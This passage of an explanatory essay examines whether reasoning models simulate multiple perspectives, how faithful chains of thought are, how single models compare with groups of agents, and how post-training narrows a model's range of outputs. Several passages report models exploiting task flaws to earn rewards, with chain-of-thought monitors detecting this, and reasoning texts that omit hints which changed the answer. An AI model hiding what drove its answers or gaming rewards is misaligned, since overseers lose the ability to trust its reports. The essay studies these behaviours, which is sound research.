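Two of the behaviours Nyandwi and colleagues studied resemble ones in Kim and colleagues' study, although Nyandwi and colleagues didn't count viewpoints. Considering alternatives is similar to a perspective shift, and self-correction is similar to a conflict. On the same problem, self-correction was associated with a large gain in accuracy and considering alternatives with a small one. This is slightly more consistent with a single viewpoint checking its work than with a discussion between viewpoints. The evidence is indirect because the studies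 used different models and definitions.

One of Kim and colleagues' own results suggests the opposite. In their analysis of the 8,262 problems, checking, backtracking and similar strategies explained almost none of R1's advantage unless social behaviours had prompted them. But their definition of checking, taken from work on Countdown, is comparing a result with a target. Most questions about chemistry or logic don't supply a target, so the judge may have missed much of the checking.

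### Whether the extra words only add computation

Reasoning models might also do better because writing more gives them more forward passes, whatever the words mean. In *Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024), Pfau, Merrill and Bowman trained small transformers to write rows of dots before answering. The networks could then solve artificial problems that they couldn't solve when they answered immediately. But they needed specially designed training to learn to use the dots, so extra forward passes alone may not explain much of what R1 does.

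Kim and colleagues argue that computation alone is not the explanation. Their strongest evidence is the experiment comparing dialogue with monologue, because both groups of models wrote out their reasoning and one still learned faster. This evidence would be stronger if the dialogue and monologue examples had differed only in the number of speakers.

Latent reasoning could provide another test, because a model that reasons this way does not write conversational words such as "wait" and "we". If it performed as well as a comparable model that writes out its reasoning, conversational text would not be necessary for that level of performance. The model could still represent several viewpoints internally, but researchers would have to look for them with probes and steering.

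### Whether the text reflects the computation

A chain of thought can also leave out what determined the answer. Turpin and colleagues (2023), in *Language Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, gave models example questions in which the correct option was always (A). The models then chose (A) more often on new questions, and their explanations gave other reasons for the choice, almost never mentioning the pattern.

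Reasoning models also don't always mention what influenced their answers. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025), Anthropic researchers added hints to questions and looked at cases where a hint had changed the model's answer. R1 mentioned the hint in 39% of these cases and Claude 3.7 Sonnet in 25%. An argument between two chemists in R1's text might therefore leave out something that influenced the result, though omitting a hint doesn't show that the rest of the text was irrelevant.

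A model's written reasoning is often informative. Nyandwi and colleagues cite Baker and colleagues (2025), who found that GPT-4o could read the chains of thought of stronger models and effectively detect when those models were exploiting flaws in their tasks to earn rewards.

Nyandwi and colleagues' own data include many correct answers that followed faulty reasoning. On one mathematics test, when GPT-4o found at least one fault in the written reasoning, reasoning models still answered correctly 40.8% of the time and other models 17.8%. The models may have noticed and repaired the faults, or the answers may not have depended on the faulty steps. The percentages also include "lucky guesses" (correct answers with wrong reasoning), because the definition of a recovery covers them.

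Kim and colleagues examined the diversity of R1's reasoning by giving its finished texts to a Llama model and recording which of Llama's features became active. This internal evidence doesn't settle whether R1 simulated multiple perspectives, because it shows how Llama represents the text, which could differ from how R1 produced it. Llama could represent several perspectives while reading a text even if R1 didn't simulate them while writing it.

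Their steering experiment acts on the model that writes the answer. But steering changes both the network's activity and its text, so either could have caused the improvement. Researchers could separate the two effects by giving the steered text to an unsteered copy to finish. They could then repeat the test with the expressions of surprise removed and every calculation kept. If accuracy stayed the same, the conversational wording would have had little effect once the calculations were written.

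### Separating two viewpoints from one that checks itself

Kim and colleagues write that their goal is "not to take sides" on whether the texts are discussions among simulated groups or one mind's simulation of such discussions. They don't claim to have found separate minds in the model. Both options involve simulating a discussion, but a model could instead have learned that writing "wait" before checking a result tends to help.

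An experiment could distinguish these possibilities by giving the characters different rules. Suppose a model writes a conversation between Ann, who always subtracts the smaller digit from the larger in each column, and Ben, who subtracts correctly. Ben objects when Ann answers 26 to 52 − 38, but the model has been told that neither character ever changes method. The next problem is 94 − 57. If the model keeps the viewpoints separate, Ann will answer 43, and Ben will be able to predict her mistake. If it has one viewpoint that corrects itself, Ann will probably accept Ben's objection and answer 37.

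The researchers could then look for Ann's rule inside the network and replace it with the correct one. This should change Ann's answers and Ben's predictions about her, but not Ben's own answers. If the model were instead using a single viewpoint that corrects itself, the same change would probably affect both characters' answers.

Spontaneous reasoning is harder to test because nobody has specified the characters or their beliefs, but researchers could still look for lasting differences between the characters. For example, if a verifier rejects an assumption, a separate planner might keep relying on it, whereas a single reasoner who accepted the objection would drop it.

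In R1's chemistry reasoning, the Associative Expert and the Critical Verifier seem to have the same belief about the starting material, so the example is weaker by this standard than it first looks. The expert had already written "but here it's a diene" before the verifier objected that the material isn't benzene. The expert then brings up a benzene compound again and the verifier repeats the objection, but one chemist would do the same if she kept returning to a useful comparison and reminding herself of its limits.

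## Comparisons of one model with a group of models

If one model can simulate several perspectives, it should do as well as a group of agents that each hold one of them. Researchers have often compared single models with groups, though usually to find out whether groups are worth the extra computation.

The group is usually several copies of one model. An ordinary program gives each copy its own instructions, such as "you are a careful logician", and passes messages between them. In a debate, the copies answer a question separately, read one another's answers and answer again, and the program takes a majority vote. In other arrangements, one copy plans, another does the work and a third checks it. *Thinking with Many Minds* (Park, Maciejovsky and Puranam, 2025) recommends simulated discussions of this kind for planning and policymaking, because people find it hard to keep several viewpoints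 in mind and distinct.

### One model in place of several copies

A language model's output depends only on its parameters and the text it receives, so two copies with different instructions are the same function applied to two inputs. Jiawei Xu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking the Value of Multi-Agent Workflow*, turn this observation into a proposition. At step $t$, the program picks an agent $i_t$ with instructions $p_{i_t}$. The shared model $b$ then writes a message based on those instructions and the conversation so far, $h_{t-1}$:

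$$m_t \sim b(\cdot \mid p_{i_t}, h_{t-1}).$$

A single model can replace all the agents if the program swaps in the right instructions before each turn and shows the model the same conversation. Both arrangements then draw every message from the same probabilities, so by induction their complete transcripts have the same distribution.

The proposition has three conditions:

- Tools, such as a calculator or a web search, must return the same result for the same input.
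- The choice of who acts next may depend only on the visible conversation and the tools' results.
- The model must choose its tokens deterministically, or use the same random numbers in both arrangements.

The last condition is stricter than necessary. Shared random numbers make the transcripts identical word for word, but independent draws would also give them the same distribution.

Xu and colleagues tested the idea with GPT-4o mini, using workflows designed automatically by an existing system, AFlow, and by their own, OneFlow. They ran each workflow first with separate agents and then as one long conversation with a single model. The scores are percentages:

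| Test | AFlow, separate agents | AFlow, one model | OneFlow, separate agents | OneFlow, one model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval (programming) | 90.1 | 91.1 | 91.6 | 92.1 |
| MBPP (programming) | 78.8 | 78.8 | 81.1 | 81.4 |
| GSM8K (school mathematics) | 93.6 | 92.9 | 93.0 | 93.3 |
| MATH (harder mathematics) | 55.6 | 53.8 | 53.4 | 54.1 |
| HotpotQA (combining facts) | 72.1 | 68.4 | 73.5 | 73.5 |
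| DROP (reading) | 83.1 | 81.1 | 81.1 | 81.7 |

The single model matched or slightly beat the OneFlow groups on every test. It did worse than the AFlow groups on four of the six tests, scoring 3.7 points lower on HotpotQA. This doesn't contradict the proposition, because the single model had the whole conversation in its context, which was more than the separate agents had. The extra context can help or harm. For example, if a workflow asks three agents for independent answers, a single model will have its first answer in context when it writes the second.

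The proposition also relies on the program to decide whose turn it is and supply the instructions, so it doesn't show that a model could switch between Galen and the bacteriologist without outside help. It also doesn't show that the model would play either of them well, because if the model plays Galen badly, it will play him equally badly in both arrangements.

Agents with private information are also difficult to simulate in a shared conversation, because every character can read everything written there. If Galen writes down a private suspicion that the patient is lying, the bacteriologist will read it on his next turn. Similarly, a single model playing both sides of twenty questions would see the written name of the object before guessing it. Giving each character a separate context solves this problem, but one model with several contexts is the same as a group of copies of that model.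 For identical agents, the comparison is therefore between one context and several. The proposition doesn't cover groups of different models.

### How groups score against a single agent

Fu, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Do More Agents Help?*, compared six multi-agent systems with a single agent on ten tests of reasoning, programming, reading, and following instructions. Every system used GPT-4.1 and answered the same 3,302 questions three times.

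| System | Accuracy | Average tokens per question |
|---|---|---|
| EvoAgent | 79.70% | 30,037 |
| Single agent | 76.65% | 23,713 |
| ChatEval | 74.94% | 103,023 |
| LLM-Debate | 74.69% | 32,987 |
| Jarvis | 69.32% | 8,654 |
| CAMEL | 68.59% | 7,725 |
| AutoGen | 67.89% | 11,635 |

Only EvoAgent, which revises its agents' instructions as it goes, beat the single agent. The other five trailed by 1.71 to 8.76 percentage points. EvoAgent's lead was consistent across the three runs but uneven across the tests. It had about 101 more correct answers per run than the single agent, and about 65 of them came from BBH, a set of reasoning problems.

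Some of the other systems beat the single agent on particular tests. ChatEval scored 22 points higher at following detailed instructions, although it solved only 4% of a set of competition mathematics problems, compared with 49% for the single agent. On GAIA, a test that involves searching the web and reading files, Jarvis scored 46.67% and the single agent 37.58%, though Fu and colleagues ran this test only once. They also rebuilt all six systems on a common framework, so the original versions might score differently.

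Groups often use more computation than single agents, which makes their successes hard to interpret. *Single-Agent LLMs Outperform Multi-Agent Systems on Multi-Hop Reasoning* (2026) reports that single agents matched or beat groups on questions that require combining several facts when both could use the same number of tokens for reasoning. The paper explains this with the data processing inequality. If an agent with context $C$ writes a message $M$ to another agent, the message can't contain more information about the answer $Y$ than the context did:

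$$I(Y; M) \le I(Y; C).$$

The inequality is a good reason to expect information loss when agents pass each other summaries, but it doesn't account for the work of extracting an answer. A sudoku puzzle contains all the information needed to solve it, but receiving the solution still saves the work of finding it.

### What equal scores show

Equal scores on a task don't show that a single model and a group of models have the same perspectives. For example, each could answer 80 of 100 questions correctly but miss a different 20, so that on 40 questions one is right and the other is wrong.

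Most of these tests also have one correct answer per question, so they penalise faithful simulation of anyone who is mistaken. A group that followed a convincing simulation of Galen would do very badly on a modern medical exam. A model that ignored its instructions and answered as a modern doctor would score higher but simulate Galen less faithfully.

### How debate can lower accuracy

*Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (Wynn, Satija and Hadfield, 2025) tested debates among three agents, using GPT-4o-mini and two weaker models in ten combinations. The agents answered each question, then revised their answers over two rounds after reading each other's reasoning. The paper compared the majority vote after the debate with the majority vote on the first answers.

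On questions about everyday knowledge, debate lowered the accuracy of all ten groups, though some of the drops were small and may have been due to chance. On school mathematics, it raised the accuracy of six groups and lowered that of four. The largest drop was on MMLU, a test covering 57 subjects, where the accuracy of a group with one copy of the second-best model and two of the weakest fell from 40% to 28%, below the 34% the weakest model scored alone.

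Wynn and colleagues found that agents often abandoned correct answers to agree with the others. The instructions may have encouraged this, because each agent was told to use the others' reasoning "as additional advice". Fu and colleagues saw a similar pattern in one ChatEval run on school mathematics. Of 371 answers they could trace, 36 went from right to wrong and only 6 from wrong to right.

An agent that gives way too easily simulates a perspective poorly, even when giving way improves the score. If an agent playing Galen hears two bacteriologists and agrees that the patient has an infection, the group's answer improves, but Galen's viewpoint is lost. Wynn and colleagues didn't give their agents viewpoints to defend, so their results don't show how easily a model firmly instructed to reason as Galen would give in.

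### Groups of different models

Copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, much like one person guessing repeatedly. Suppose three agents are each right 70% of the time. If their errors are independent, a majority vote is right with probability

$$0.7^3 + 3 \times 0.7^2 \times 0.3 = 0.784.$$

If they always make the same errors, voting leaves them at 70%.

Yang, Qu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Agent Scaling in LLM-Based Multi-Agent Systems via Diversity*, tested this with three open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, made by different developers. They ran groups of 2 to 16 agents on seven tests of reasoning and knowledge. The table gives the best average accuracy at any group size:

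| Group | Voting | Debate |
|---|---|---|
| Identical copies | 65.49% | 65.48% |
| Copies with different personas | 66.01% | 66.08% |
| Different models | 71.54% | 71.33% |
| Different models with different personas | 76.86% | 77.43% |

Personas alone added about half a percentage point, while different models added about six. This suggests that separate training provides a kind of diversity that changing one model's instructions doesn't, at least with brief personas such as "an expert mathematician".

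However, the figures for single-model groups are averages over the three models. If groups of copies of each of the three models scored 75%, 63% and 58%, their average would be about 65%. A mixed group at 71.5% would beat that average but score lower than the copies of the best model. In Wynn and colleagues' experiments, replacing one of three copies of GPT-4o mini with a weaker model changed the score of the initial vote by at most 1.4 points, which is within the margin of error. This is a limited test, because two copies that agree can always outvote the third agent. Xu and colleagues also tried a workflow that combined GPT-4o mini with Claude 3.5 Haiku. It never beat the best single-model workflow by more than 0.4 points, and on one programming test it trailed by 5.1 points.

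The evidence that groups of different models outperform a single model is stronger for variety than for accuracy. *Diversity Collapse in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) reports that, across 20 topics, a group of different models produced a more varied set of ideas than any of the study's original single-model groups. A more varied set could still include more bad ideas.

Yang and colleagues also measured how varied the agents' reasoning was. They converted each agent's text into a list of numbers representing its meaning and calculated how similar the lists were. From the eigenvalues $\lambda_j$ of the table of similarities, scaled to add up to 1, they computed an effective number of different answers:

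$$K^* = 2^{-\sum_j \lambda_j \log_2 \lambda_j}.$$

This measure is 1 if all the texts are identical and equals the number of agents if the texts have nothing in common. For two texts with a similarity of 0.9, it is about 1.2.

When identical copies of a model voted on answers to a set of science questions, adding personas raised $K^*$, a measure of variety in their text, from 1.20 to 1.35, but raised accuracy only from 81.3% to 81.5%. Using different models instead raised $K^*$ less, to 1.25, and accuracy more, to 83.8%. The personas apparently changed what the copies wrote more than which questions they got wrong. Variety in text is therefore a poor guide to how many perspectives a group contains.

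### Training a scaffold into a model

A scaffold can also move from the outside program into a model's own habits. Jansen (2026), in *What If Chain-of-Thought Is Not Enough?*, trained five sizes of the open model Qwen3.5 to reason in a fixed structure called Question-Option-Criteria. The model states the decision, lists the options and the criteria, gives each criterion $c$ a weight $w_c$, and scores how well each option $o$ meets it. It then picks the option with the highest total:

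$$\text{total}(o) = \sum_c w_c\, s_{o,c}.$$

For the fish packer's cough, Galen might give "warms the body" a weight of 5 and "dries the body" a weight of 3. A hot, dry remedy that scores 5 and 4 on these criteria gets $5 \times 5 + 3 \times 4 = 37$. Barley soup scores 1 on both and gets 8. A bacteriologist could use the same scoring method with completely different criteria, so a model that has learned the method hasn't necessarily learned Galen's framework or the bacteriologist's.

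Jansen tested the models on 100 decisions. He checked their arithmetic and had another model compare their answers with those of the same models before this training:

| Parameters | Decisions with every calculation correct | Times the judge preferred the trained model |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 billion | 2 | 98 |
| 2 billion | 15 | 87 |
| 4 billion | 65 | 82 |
| 9 billion | 87 | 79 |
| 27 billion | 95 | 61 |

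The smallest model almost never carried out the procedure correctly, yet the judge preferred its new answers nearly every time. Correct use of the scaffold can't explain that improvement. The 27-billion-parameter model wrote the training examples, so the smaller ones may only have learned to write more like it. Jansen describes the training as changing a model's "internal thinking model", but the calculations appear in the text the model writes before answering. The results don't show that these calculations happen within a single forward pass.

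*AgentArk* (Luo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) trained single models on debates. In the main experiments, five copies of a large model debated each problem, and smaller models learned from the reasoning that led to correct answers. Luo and colleagues especially valued cases where an agent corrected an initial mistake after criticism. Their most reliable method also trained a second model to score each step of the reasoning and used the scores as rewards.

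The training improved single models by 4.8% on average, but they still performed slightly worse than the full debate. Average gains were 4–6% on the kind of problem used in training and 1–3% on other kinds. Gains were smallest on medical questions, which depend more on factual knowledge. Some of the gain may have come from the larger model's greater skill rather than from the debate.

Luo and colleagues' results are evidence that one model can learn to correct itself from the record of a group. They are much weaker evidence that it can learn the group's perspectives, because the copies started with the same knowledge and the training data left out reasoning that ended in a wrong answer. That filter would exclude Galen's reasoning, for example, whenever one of his characteristic mistakes led to a wrong answer.

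### How post-training narrows a model's range

Post-training may also make copies of a model agree with one another. Karouzos, Tan and Aletras (2026), in *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?*, studied this in Olmo 3, a family of open models with released versions from each stage of training. They generated 16 answers to each prompt in 15 tasks and measured how much the answers differed in meaning.

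The reasoning version kept 38% of the base model's diversity, and the ordinary chat version kept 34%. Versions that went straight from pre-training to reinforcement learning kept 93%. The reasoning version lost most of its diversity when it learned from example answers written by two other models, and the loss was 78% on prompts about contested values. This suggests that the choice of examples matters a lot. Making the model answer without writing out its reasoning didn't restore any of the lost diversity.

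Some of the loss is desirable, because a model that stops giving wrong answers will vary less. The measure can also miss disagreement. On the prompts about values, the reasoning model's answers had become similar in overall meaning but still contradicted one another, and Karouzos and colleagues couldn't tell whether the contradictions reflected different positions or confusion. *Annotations Mitigate Post-Training Mode Collapse* (2026) found that chat versions of Qwen2.5 and Llama 3 told less varied stories than their base models. Larger chat models mostly told less varied stories than smaller ones.

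Reward-based training can make a model express one opinion almost every time, even if that opinion earns only slightly more reward than the alternative. In an idealised version, training multiplies the probability of each answer by $e^{\beta r}$, where $r$ is the answer's reward and $\beta$ is the strength of the training. Suppose a model initially expresses two opinions equally often, and one earns 0.1 more reward. After training, the model expresses that opinion 73% of the time with $\beta = 10$ and 99.3% of the time with $\beta = 50$.

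Dierking, Shapira and Boehmer (2026), in *What Is Lost in Post-Training?*, tested whether a model that usually gives one opinion can still give the other on request. Their questions were about everyday decisions that set one cultural value against another, such as individual choice against loyalty to a group. They trained three models, one value at a time, to favour one side. As training continued, the models increasingly chose the favoured side even when the prompt explicitly asked for the other. They also became worse at recognising which answer the other side would give, so most of the failures weren't simple refusals.

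Dierking and colleagues gave the most heavily trained Llama models a little extra practice at matching answers to values. On new questions, the models' success at giving the requested side's answer rose from near zero to over 90%, and they mostly kept their new default opinions. Part of this recovery may have occurred because the practice questions were worded like the test questions. Even before the extra practice, some models that no longer picked the opposing answer from a list could still argue for it in their own words, although this ability also declined with more of the original training.

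Dierking and colleagues designed the training to be one-sided, so the amount of narrowing in commercial chatbots could be quite different. They also propose limiting it by penalising a model when its mix of expressed opinions departs from a chosen target. If ordinary training would produce a 99-to-1 split and the target is even, a medium-strength penalty gives about 91 to 9. In preliminary tests on two pairs of values, a Llama model trained this way learned to favour one side on the first value while moving closer to the target mix on the second.
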